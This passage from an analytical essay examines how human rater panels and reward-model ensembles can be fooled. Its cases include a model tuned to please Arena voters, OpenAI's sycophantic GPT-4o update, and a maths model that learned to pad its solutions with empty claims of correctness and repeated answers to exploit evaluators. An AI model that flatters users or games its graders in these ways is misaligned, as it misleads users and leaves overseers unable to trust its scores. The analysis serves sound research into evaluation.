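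Adjusting for a list of features can correct too much or too little. If longer answers win because they are more complete, adjusting for length takes away credit they deserve. A confident tone that wins votes keeps its advantage if it isn't on the list. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's correction to emoji and emotional tone. They concede that positive answers may also be better, which votes alone cannot settle. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival site that also corrects for loading time, which isn't a feature of the text. As of 2026, the case for such corrections remained incomplete, since the one by Zilinskas and colleagues had not clearly improved the French ranking.

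A dispute in April 2025 showed what a developer could gain by tuning a model to voters' preferences. Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on Arena, by then called LMArena, which put it near the top. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. The site promised to tighten its rules and released more than 2,000 of the model's contests (both statements are quoted in Willison, 2025).

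The answers in those contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released to the public, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style may not explain the whole gap. Still, the voters could not tell that they were judging a model tuned to please them, and more votes would only have made its score more precise.

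OpenAI ran into a related problem later that month, with the GPT-4o update that encouraged a user who felt like a prophet. According to the company's May 2025 account, the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it, and the routine tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went by the users' approval. It began to withdraw the update three days after release and later called the launch a mistake.

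Those users' ratings can only be checked against OpenAI's later judgement, not an exam mark or final score, so this case is weaker evidence than the football bets. It still suggests that the choice of raters matters. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, so the flattery is meant for them. Even a much smaller panel of outsiders, like the annotators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, might have approved of the update less than the users did.

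### Ten raters and one explanation

Crowds also check the AI systems that now do much of the rating. *Machine Bullshit* used a language model to judge whether chatbot answers contained empty rhetoric, paltering (misleading people with true statements), weasel words or unverified claims, and compared its judgments with people's in two studies.

In the main study, 1,200 participants saw the conversations without the judge's opinion. Ten people assessed each of 30 answers for each kind of bullshit. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge still matched the majority on 70% to 90% of the answers, and on every answer where at least eight of the ten people agreed.

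Another 300 people took part in a validation study, again with ten for each of 30 scenarios. This time they read the judge's verdict and reasoning before saying whether they agreed. The researchers counted a scenario as agreement if at least six of the ten agreed with the judge.

| Kind of bullshit | Majority matched the judge without seeing its reasoning | Individuals agreed after reading its reasoning | Majority agreed after reading its reasoning |
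|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 70% | 96% | 100% |
| Paltering | 70% | 92% | 100% |
| Weasel words | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| Unverified claims | 90% | 89% | 100% |

The 100s in the last column are weaker confirmation than they look, because they follow almost automatically from the column before. If each of ten people independently agrees with the judge 89% of the time, at least six of them will agree with the judge on more than 99% of scenarios. The vote removed the scattered dissent but added no evidence that the judge was right. A mistaken explanation that convinced nine readers in ten would have produced the same 100s.

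All ten raters had read the same argument before answering, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably anchored them, pulling their opinions towards the judge's. The two studies asked different questions, so the rise from 70% to 100% doesn't measure the size of that pull. But individual agreement was highest for empty rhetoric, where the judge had matched unprompted majorities on only 70% of answers, and lowest for unverified claims, where it had matched them on 90%. With four categories and 30 scenarios, this pattern could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the argument most influenced people when they least knew what to look for.

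Asking each rater for a verdict before and after they read the judge's explanation would separate the two effects. The first verdicts would test the judge, and any changes would show how persuasive its reasoning was.

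## What happens when a model is optimised against a panel

When a developer trains an AI system on a panel's ratings, or uses them to choose among candidate answers, answers the panel likes become more common. If some of those answers are persuasive but wrong, the panel then has to judge more of the answers it is worst at judging.

Even mild selection by a panel can make persuasive wrong answers more common. Suppose a fifth of a system's answers to a question are wrong but persuasive, and the rest are plain and correct. The system writes four candidates, and a large panel scores them. Most raters prefer the persuasive answers, so one wins whenever the four include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Users then get a persuasive wrong answer almost three times as often as they would without selection, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

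### A panel that becomes worse than one rater

In the thousand-item example, a rater was right on 75% of ordinary items and 30% of persuasive ones, and a fifth of the items were persuasive. The table keeps the raters the same and changes only the share of persuasive items.

| Share of persuasive items | Accuracy of one rater | Majority of seven | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
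| 20% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A panel of seven is right about 18 percentage points more often than one rater on ordinary items and about 17 points less often on persuasive ones. The gain and the loss balance when about 51% of items are persuasive. Above that share, the developer would get more accurate labels from one rater than from the panel.

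A developer who tested this panel before training would have found it 77% accurate, compared with 66% for one rater, and would have had good reason to use it. But the test covered only the answers the system was writing at the time. The panel's ratings wouldn't reveal a later drop in its accuracy, because approval can rise while misleading answers become more common, as happened in *Machine Bullshit*. To detect the drop, the developer would have to repeat the accuracy test on the trained system's responses to questions with known answers.

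Optimisation doesn't necessarily raise the share of persuasive items. Raters also like correct answers, so a system that can learn to be right may gain more approval that way. This seems to have happened when critics reran one of the experiments by Wen and colleagues and let the model read the whole story. The danger is greatest on questions that a model struggles to answer correctly but can easily answer convincingly.

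### How far selection can inflate a panel's score

Every score is partly quality and partly error, so the winner among many candidates probably owes some of its score to a favourable error. The amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality is its overstatement. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on its average size when a developer picks the best of K candidates:

$$\text{expected overstatement} \le \sqrt{2\,v\,\log K}$$

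Here log is the natural logarithm, and *v* is the variance of the error in the panel's mean score across candidate answers to the same question. An error that raises every candidate's score equally doesn't affect which one wins, so this version of the formula leaves it out. The limit holds if large errors are no more likely than they would be under a normal distribution with variance *v*.

Like the variance of any panel's error, *v* has a shared part and a rater-specific part, and averaging across raters reduces only the rater-specific part. Suppose each part is 0.5 for a single rater.

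| Panel | *v* | Limit for K = 32 | Limit for K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 2.63 | 3.53 |
| Nine raters | 0.56 | 1.96 | 2.63 |
| Very large panel | 0.50 | 1.86 | 2.50 |
| Nine raters with no shared error | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.18 |

Nine raters lower the limit from 2.63 to 1.96, but raising K from 32 to 512 brings it back to 2.63. A developer whose reward model does the scoring can easily make that change, since the extra candidates need no extra human labels. Because the limit depends on *v* multiplied by log K, squaring the number of candidates cancels the effect of halving *v*. Even with a very large panel, the limit therefore returns to 2.63 once K reaches 1,024. If the nine raters shared no error, returning to 2.63 would take about 35 trillion candidates.

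Afrin and Shihab show that the winner falls short of the best of the K candidates by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, which is twice the limit on the overstatement. The loss can exceed the overstatement because the panel may also have underrated the best answer.

These are upper limits, and typical effects are smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated panels of one to eight judges with normally distributed errors, using 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%. The effects are smaller partly because a high score usually reflects some real quality as well as a lucky error.

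The formula also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions given what the search has found. Training can break that condition. If a system finds a style the whole panel overrates, it can use that style to get the same favourable error repeatedly, rather than by chance. Afrin and Shihab say their result doesn't cover training in which this happens.

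They also tested panels of real reward models. In the first audit, two small language models wrote the candidates. With 32 candidates per question, moving from one judge to four reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one writer and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This audit used another reward model to measure quality. It also tested only one panel of four, so the improvement may partly reflect which judges were on it.

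The second audit avoided both problems. It used school mathematics problems with known answers and compared all 31 panels that five judges can form. With 32 candidates, the five judges together overstated the winner by 0.107 less than a single judge did, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. They also picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. The panel therefore reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice of answers. Choosing by the five judges' mean score gave a correct answer on only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates.

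The model that wrote those candidates solved only 3% of its attempts, so the figures may differ for a more capable model. Neither audit used human raters. Afrin and Shihab also devised a way to certify a limit for a particular panel by checking each answer against two outside measures of quality. With 80 pairs of answers, the certified limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight one would require about 100,000 pairs.

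### Separate votes or one majority label

A developer with seven labels on an item can train the reward model on all seven or only on the majority's choice, and the two methods produce different scores. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 70% of raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer, a reward model trained on separate votes learns a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A majority of seven chooses that answer 87% of the time, so training on majority labels produces a gap of about 1.94.

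Majority labels sharpen correct preferences too. On an ordinary item, where 75% of raters prefer the better answer, the gap grows from 1.10 to 2.58. To see what this does to a trained system, we can use a standard result about training with a KL penalty of weight λ. If training reaches its best possible outcome, and one kind of answer scores Δ points above another, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

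The odds are how often the system writes the first kind of answer relative to the second. Suppose λ is 1 and a fifth of the system's answers to each question are wrong before optimisation.

| | Wrong answers to ordinary questions | Wrong answers to persuasive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| After training on separate votes | 8% | 37% |
| After training on the majority of seven | 2% | 63% |

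If a fifth of the questions are persuasive, as before, the two formats give almost the same total error, 13.5% with separate votes and 14.2% with majority labels. But persuasive wrong answers make up just over half of the errors with separate votes and about 90% with majority labels. A developer who compared only the totals would see little reason to prefer either format.

In this example, majority labels act much like extra optimisation pressure. Raising λ from 1 to about 2.3 would bring persuasive errors back to 37% and ordinary ones to about 8%. A developer who switches to majority labels without changing λ has therefore more than doubled the pressure, perhaps unintentionally. Best-of-K selection differs because it depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

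*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses the same choice for simple statistical models with two possible labels. Training on the majority of *m* labels stretches the fitted scores by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of *m*, while training on separate votes leaves the scale correct. When the model's formula for turning scores into vote shares is right, the variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* with separate votes, compared with 1/√*m* with majority labels.

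Majority labels are the more robust choice for a developer who doubts the formula. Cheng and colleagues find that if the formula is wrong, extra separate votes per item no longer make the estimate more precise, while majority labels continue to improve it at their slower rate. Neither format removes errors that the labelers share. Cheng and colleagues assume that all labelers apply the same underlying rule and treat that rule as the truth, so if the rule favors confident prose, both methods will learn that preference.

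Training a reward model on majority labels instead of separate votes can also change which answer it ranks first. Suppose raters compare three answers to a question in pairs. A showy wrong answer beats each of the other two with 55% of the vote, and a clear correct answer beats a muddled one with 90%. A reward model trained on separate votes ranks answers by their average share of the vote, so the correct answer comes first with 67.5%, ahead of the showy one with 55%. A reward model trained on majority labels ranks answers by the number of comparisons they win, so the showy answer comes first.

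Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider the second ranking better. They use the principle from voting theory that an answer a majority prefers to every rival should come first. They prove that majority labels guarantee this and separate votes don't. The principle is attractive when raters are expressing preferences, such as which of three stories they enjoy, but when most raters are mistaken about a fact, it puts the mistaken answer first.

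Separate votes can also fail. If the correct answer won 55% of the votes against each of its two rivals, and the showy answer won 90% against the muddled one, separate votes would rank the showy answer first, while majority labels would rank the correct one first. The choice between the two formats matters only when a developer collects several labels per comparison. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually collect only one, in which case the formats are the same.

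A developer can also try to preserve the panel's vote shares. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Xiao and colleagues argue that if 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, a system that always gives the first answer ignores the minority. They found that a small set of reward models with different preferences matched annotators' vote shares better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice. Most of the improvement came from the first six or so models. This method keeps dissent that a majority label would erase, but it doesn't show whether the dissenters are right.

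### From biased raters to a sycophantic model

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, is a good case for studying how a bias passes from raters to a system. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from the labels to the reward model, and from the reward model to the trained system.

Before training, a system sometimes endorses the user's false belief and sometimes corrects it. Gentle training makes endorsements more common if they score higher on average than corrections. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the system's responses were split between the two before training. If it almost always corrected the user, there are few endorsements to reinforce.

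Under stronger pressure, the average score no longer reliably predicts which answers become more common. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 98% of endorsements score 0 and the other 2% are so charming that they score 5. Endorsements average only 0.1, so gentle training makes them rarer. But with λ = 1, training multiplies the frequency of each answer by an amount proportional to $e^{r}$, which averages 3.95 for endorsements and 1.65 for corrections. Endorsements therefore become more common, and nearly all of the increase comes from the charming 2%. A panel that scored a small sample of the original answers might not have seen any of these charming endorsements.

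In the first stage, Shapira and colleagues explain where the difference in scores comes from. For every pair of one endorsement and one correction, they convert the share of raters who prefer the endorsement into log-odds, then average the results. They prove that if the reward model's formula fits the raters' choices, endorsements score higher on average exactly when this number is positive.

Because the calculation uses log-odds, lopsided votes count for more than close ones. Nine pairs in which 55% of raters prefer the endorsement contribute a total of 1.8, while one pair in which 95% prefer the correction contributes −2.9. Raters could therefore lean slightly towards flattery in nine pairs out of ten and still produce a reward model that discourages it on average.

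Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest an incorrect answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsements had the higher average score.

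The tilt also predicted the effect of selection. On the large minority of prompts where endorsements scored higher, picking the best of N answers made the system more sycophantic as N grew, while on the rest it made the system less sycophantic. Across all prompts, the system was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

This experiment tests reward models, so it doesn't establish that raters' biases caused the tilt. The reward models could have learned it from a flaw in their training data or failed to recognise which answer was correct. The mathematical argument also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training. It describes the direction of a bias's effect more reliably than its size.

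Shapira and colleagues expect independent raters to produce less sycophantic systems, though they didn't test this. A rater may prefer an answer that endorses a false belief because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the belief. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers. The conjecture fits the behaviour of the human annotators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

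Independent raters help less when a misconception is widespread. If a user wrongly believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and most raters believe it too, they will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with the user. Taking the majority label from seven raters then widens the gap in scores, as it did for persuasive answers in general.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough that training doesn't make such endorsements more common than they were before it. They prove that this changes the trained system as little as possible while meeting that condition. But the developer needs an external check to know which beliefs are false, and a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with them. The system may learn to fool the detector too, for instance by endorsing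 a belief through what it leaves out.

### Panels of reward models

Training requires far more ratings than people can supply, so experiments on optimising against a panel mostly use an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. The best-known early study found that ensembles clearly help. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built groups of five reward models for tasks such as summarising Reddit posts and answering users' requests. The five models in a group either all started from the same pretrained model or were each pretrained separately. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

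In the summarisation task, the average single reward model picked summaries that beat the original system's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. It had learned from the same data, so it might have shared the smaller models' errors, but a separately trained language model also favoured the ensembles.

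Ensembles also delayed gaming. The score the system was trained to raise sometimes kept rising while the larger model's score fell. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles, where it occurred only with the smallest reward models. So panels can delay approval gaming and reduce overstatement even when their members learned from the same human labels.

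But the ensembles didn't prevent habits that all their members rewarded. In the original data for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the system's answers were lists. Its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error.

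Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models disagreed about borderline answers similar to those in their data, where disagreement is useful. Training moved the system towards answers unlike any in that data, and the reward models all scored those wrongly in the same way. The models in this study are small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but the explanation doesn't depend on a model's size.

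In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider a system trained on the average score of *n* reward models drawn at random from a pool. As *n* grows, the system's quality approaches what it would be if trained on the average of the whole pool, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A large ensemble is therefore as good as a perfect reward if the pool's average is accurate, but if the whole pool tends to overrate confident answers, it trains the system to give them.

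Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how quickly the effect of reward errors grows as the KL penalty weakens. Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight in the trained system by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 when λ is 1, 7.4 when it is 0.5, and 55 when it is 0.25. Adding reward models does not reduce this factor for an error they all share, so a developer who uses a bigger ensemble to justify a weaker penalty may end up with more gaming than before.

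In one experiment, a panel of language models improved the training signal at first but eventually failed. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. An evaluator model was shown each solution and asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The model being trained could also serve as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost the same as with training on the correct answers.

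Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled up with empty phrases, such as claims that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct, or they repeated the final answer over and over. The model had learned to exploit the evaluator's tendency to answer yes.

To make this harder, they replaced the single evaluator with four: the model itself and three others from different developers. They averaged the logarithms of the four scores. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. With this kind of average, one low score can pull the result down considerably. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being right and the fourth gives it only 1%, the combined score is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The model would therefore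 have gained little from high scores from three evaluators if the fourth score stayed very low. Rentschler and Roberts report that it found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly, although the solutions were wrong.

One of the crowd's four members was the model in training, and all four were small models that may have overrated confident phrasing in the same way. A larger or more varied panel might have taken longer to fool. The experiment also covers only one kind of task. The early gains were real, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have kept them. Finding that moment requires problems with known answers, because the panel's score kept rising after that point.

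Known answers also worked better when Rentschler and Roberts used them during training. In runs where the model was its own evaluator, they included the correct answer in some of the evaluator's prompts. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and slipped slightly but didn't collapse when only 1% did.

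## What disagreement between raters reveals and what it hides

Developers have known answers for only a small share of their items, but they can look for signs of error in the labels themselves. If one rater in seven objects to an answer, something may be wrong with it. Developers can find these contested items, where a panel's raters disagree, without knowing the correct answer to any of them.

A simple measure of disagreement in votes is the share of pairs of raters who chose different answers. Seven raters form 21 pairs. In the six-to-one vote on the Suez Canal, the dissenter disagrees with each of the other six raters, so six of the 21 pairs disagree, or 29%. The usual measure for scores is their variance around the panel's mean. The seven scores for the answer with the wrong date have a variance of 3.7. Without the score of 3 from the rater who knew the date, the variance would be 0.5.

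Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each call 95% of answers acceptable and pick the other 5% at random. They agree on 90.5% of answers, although neither has judged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

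Kappa is 0 for these two raters and 1 for raters who always agree. Fleiss' kappa covers larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels. Researchers often choose badly among these measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that only 11 (20%) of the papers it reviewed used a suitable measure and explained the choice.

Even a well-chosen measure shows only how consistent raters are with one another. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may raise it by encouraging superficial judgements. More effective persuasion can also raise agreement. In the thousand-item example, two raters who see each pair of answers in random order have a kappa of 0.23. If the 200 persuasive items misled 95% of raters instead of 70%, kappa would rise to 0.36, while a single rater's accuracy would fall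 from 66% to 61%.

### Why raters disagree

A split vote can have several causes. A rater may have clicked without reading. The question may be ambiguous, so raters judge different tasks. Raters may understand it the same way but have different tastes or values, or they may have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. A persuasive answer may also have won over some raters and not others, which is the only one of these causes that involves approval gaming.

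In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of disagreement in two public collections of labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which contain about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers. Leaving aside slight preferences and ties, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then classified samples of the disputed pairs by hand, allowing more than one cause for each.

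Length played a part in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 44% of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs, and formatting in 20% and 32%. About a fifth of the contested pairs in each collection involved an ambiguous request, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which one model answered by describing the software and another by acting it out. Errors played a part in 14% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Zhang and colleagues note that raters can find errors hard to detect or disagree about how much they matter.

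They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences instead of mistakes. That is convincing for a request in their data for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", which has no correct answer. It is less convincing for disagreements about length and formatting. One rater may choose a long answer because they like long answers, while another chooses it because the length makes it seem thorough, and overlooks a wrong date. Someone who classifies the pair afterwards could easily mistake persuasion for taste. The samples also contain only pairs that raters disagreed on, so they exclude any answer that fooled the whole panel.

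Differences in values are easier to identify when many people rate the same items. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But raters' traits, including combinations of traits, explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the requests.

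Some ratings don't express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a person who had rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of the cases, had formed one on the spot in another 32%, and had been careless or confused about the task in most of the rest.

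Unstable opinions don't always cancel out across a panel. Two of the requests in *PluriHarms* asked, in different words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One rater gave one request 100 and the other 0. The average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. If the requests are equivalent, as Ghafouri and colleagues judged, the wording shifted the panel's mean by about 15 points, and adding raters would not remove that shift.

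A developer can detect carelessness and unsettled opinions by showing raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. This test can't detect persuasion, because a rater who doesn't know when a canal opened will probably prefer the same persuasive wrong answer both times, and the test will count that consistency as reliability.

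### How often three raters disagree

How often a panel splits depends on the share of raters that an item misleads. If that share is *m*, three independent raters fail to agree with probability

$$1 - m^3 - (1-m)^3 = 3m(1-m)$$

| Kind of item | Raters it misleads | Panel splits | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 56% | 16% | 2% |
| Persuasive | 70% | 63% | 78% | 34% |
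| Very persuasive | 95% | 14% | 99% | 86% |

Raters split only slightly more often on items that mislead 70% of them than on ordinary items, even though the majority is five times as likely to be wrong on the misleading ones. They rarely split on items that mislead 95% of raters, so a developer who treats unanimous labels as safe would accept most of those items without further review.

In the thousand-item example, three raters split on 576 items, and 22% of those are persuasive, hardly more than the 20% in the whole set. If the persuasive items misled 95% of raters, the panel would split on about 479 items, and only 6% of those would be persuasive. A developer who searched those split items for approval gaming would find less of it than in a random sample of the same size.

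A larger panel measures the share of dissenters more precisely, but the developer still can't tell which side is right. A vote of 70 to 30 could come from an item that misleads 30% of raters or from one that misleads 70%. In Kao and Couzin's model, votes are more evenly split when a common cue misleads. In this example, the split would be 70–30 instead of 75–25, a difference too small for a developer to notice with three labels per item.

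### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Scores contain more information than votes, but they have the same limitation. In the earlier formula, a rating is the sum of the answer's quality $q_i$, the shared error $s_i$ and the rater-specific error $e_{ij}$. The panel's mean contains the same quality and the same shared error as each rating, so both disappear when the mean is subtracted. Only rater-specific errors remain. If they are independent with variance $\sigma_e^2$, the expected disagreement $D$ among *n* raters is

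$$E[D] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma_e^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one rater's total error and ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors. Afrin and Shihab derive this result and point out that averaging removes exactly the kind of error that disagreement measures.

Suppose every rater in two panels of nine has an error variance of 4. In the first panel, shared error accounts for 3 of the 4, so the expected disagreement is only 0.9, but the panel's mean has an error variance of 3.1. In the second, all the error is rater-specific, so the expected disagreement is 3.6 and the mean has an error variance of 0.4. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would get a mean with seven times the error variance.

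Disagreement can also come from raters who use the scale differently. A strict rater who takes two points off every answer to a question adds to the disagreement on all of them but doesn't change which one wins.

Afrin and Shihab's proof that ratings alone cannot reveal shared error takes only one step. Choose any amount $h_i$, which can differ from item to item, and move it from error to quality:

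$$x_{ij} = (q_i + h_i) + (s_i - h_i) + e_{ij}$$

Not a single score changes, so neither does any average, correlation or measure of agreement that a developer could calculate from them.

When raters disagree, a developer can conclude that the majority's answer is better by assuming that most raters are right on every item. But this assumption rules out the possibility that a persuasive answer has fooled most of them.

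An external check can reveal errors that all the raters share. Someone can look up the date for a single item, and a developer with a whole collection can check a random sample that includes unanimous items. If three raters labelled the thousand items, they would be wrong on 19% of the items they agreed on, or on 35% if the persuasive items misled 95% of raters. Checking 40 unanimous items would turn up about eight errors in the first case and 14 in the second. In a real panel, Kohli's nine language-model judges were wrong on 9% of the items they agreed on.

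An inaccurate check makes the shared error look larger than it is, but Afrin and Shihab show that a second check can correct this. On each item, the developer subtracts each check's result from the panel's mean, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over all items. If the checks' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the panel's errors, the checks' errors cancel out, leaving the true variance of the error in the panel's mean.

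Two such checks are hard to find where developers most need them. Afrin and Shihab compared two judge models from different families that they had kept off their panels. The judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one judge must measure quality poorly on the latter. The method is safer with checks that work in different ways, such as a program that tests an answer and a person who researches it.

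### Disagreement as a guide to training

Developers have also tried using disagreement to decide which items people should label. Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble of reward models to compare summaries in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a set people had already labelled, and revealed the label only for the one on which the ensemble's models disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

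In a separate test with known label probabilities, the correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models were too alike, because they had all started from the same language model. In earlier research, similar methods had helped in most of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks.

Newer language models have not made selecting training data by uncertainty much more useful. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each question, used an ensemble to select pairs of answers, and had a large language model label them. Training on the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes raised a model's average benchmark score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Reward models trained on the two sets did about equally well. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues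 (2026) used a single model's uncertainty and found almost no gain over random selection, although each training cycle took about 20 times as long. Their method did prevent some severe losses of ability in one small model.

Melikidze and colleagues got their best results by choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which raised the average score by 0.120 to 0.127. They argue that clear contrasts give a less noisy training signal than two answers of similar quality. That makes sense if the predictions are sound, but if the ensemble overrates a persuasive style, some of those pairs will contrast a persuasive wrong answer with a plain correct one. None of these experiments measured how well disagreement can be used to find such pairs.

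A developer can also filter raters instead of items, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with the harm ratings from *PluriHarms*. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and called a rater inconsistent if their ratings within a theme varied a lot compared with random sets of their own ratings. The more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on average. According to the paper, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

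The effect appears smaller in the paper's appendix. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and using only the less consistent raters changed another 11. The headline figure is close to the sum of the two.

Whichever figure is right, a changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, because there are no reference answers for harmfulness. The measure of consistency is also questionable. The requests within a theme range from mild to serious, so a rater who carefully distinguishes between them can look less consistent than one who rates them all 90. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

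Other methods keep every rater but give some more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability together, then uses those estimates to adjust how strongly each item affects training. Without an external check, a rater who regularly sees through a style that fools the others can look unreliable, because that rater keeps disagreeing with the label estimated to be correct.

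### What to do with a contested item

The simplest way to handle a contested item is to drop it. Zhang and colleagues mention that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement. If a lone dissenter saw through the persuasion, dropping the item is a partial success, because it discards the correct objection but also keeps the system from training on the majority's wrong label. However, a developer who counts a six-to-one split as agreement would keep the item and the wrong label.

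Dropping contested items can make the remaining labels worse. The table shows the result of applying the rule to the majority labels of three raters in the thousand-item example.

| | Persuasive items mislead 70% | Persuasive items mislead 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Items dropped | 576 | 479 |
| Wrong labels before dropping | 28% | 32% |
| Wrong labels after dropping | 19% | 35% |
| Persuasive share of remaining items | 17% | 33% |

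Dropping items that raters disagree on removes many mistakes when persuasion fools 70% of raters. When it fools 95%, this rule mostly discards ordinary items, and the share of wrong labels among the remaining items rises.

Another response is to keep the item and train on the vote share. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts individual labels into such shares, counting a tie as half a vote for each answer. The Suez vote becomes 86% for the wrong answer, which corresponds to a gap of 1.8 points between the scores. The dissenting vote limits the gap, but the wrong answer still scores higher. The method also discards items with evenly split votes, so if two raters in a panel of four spotted the error, their labels would be lost along with those of the two who missed it.

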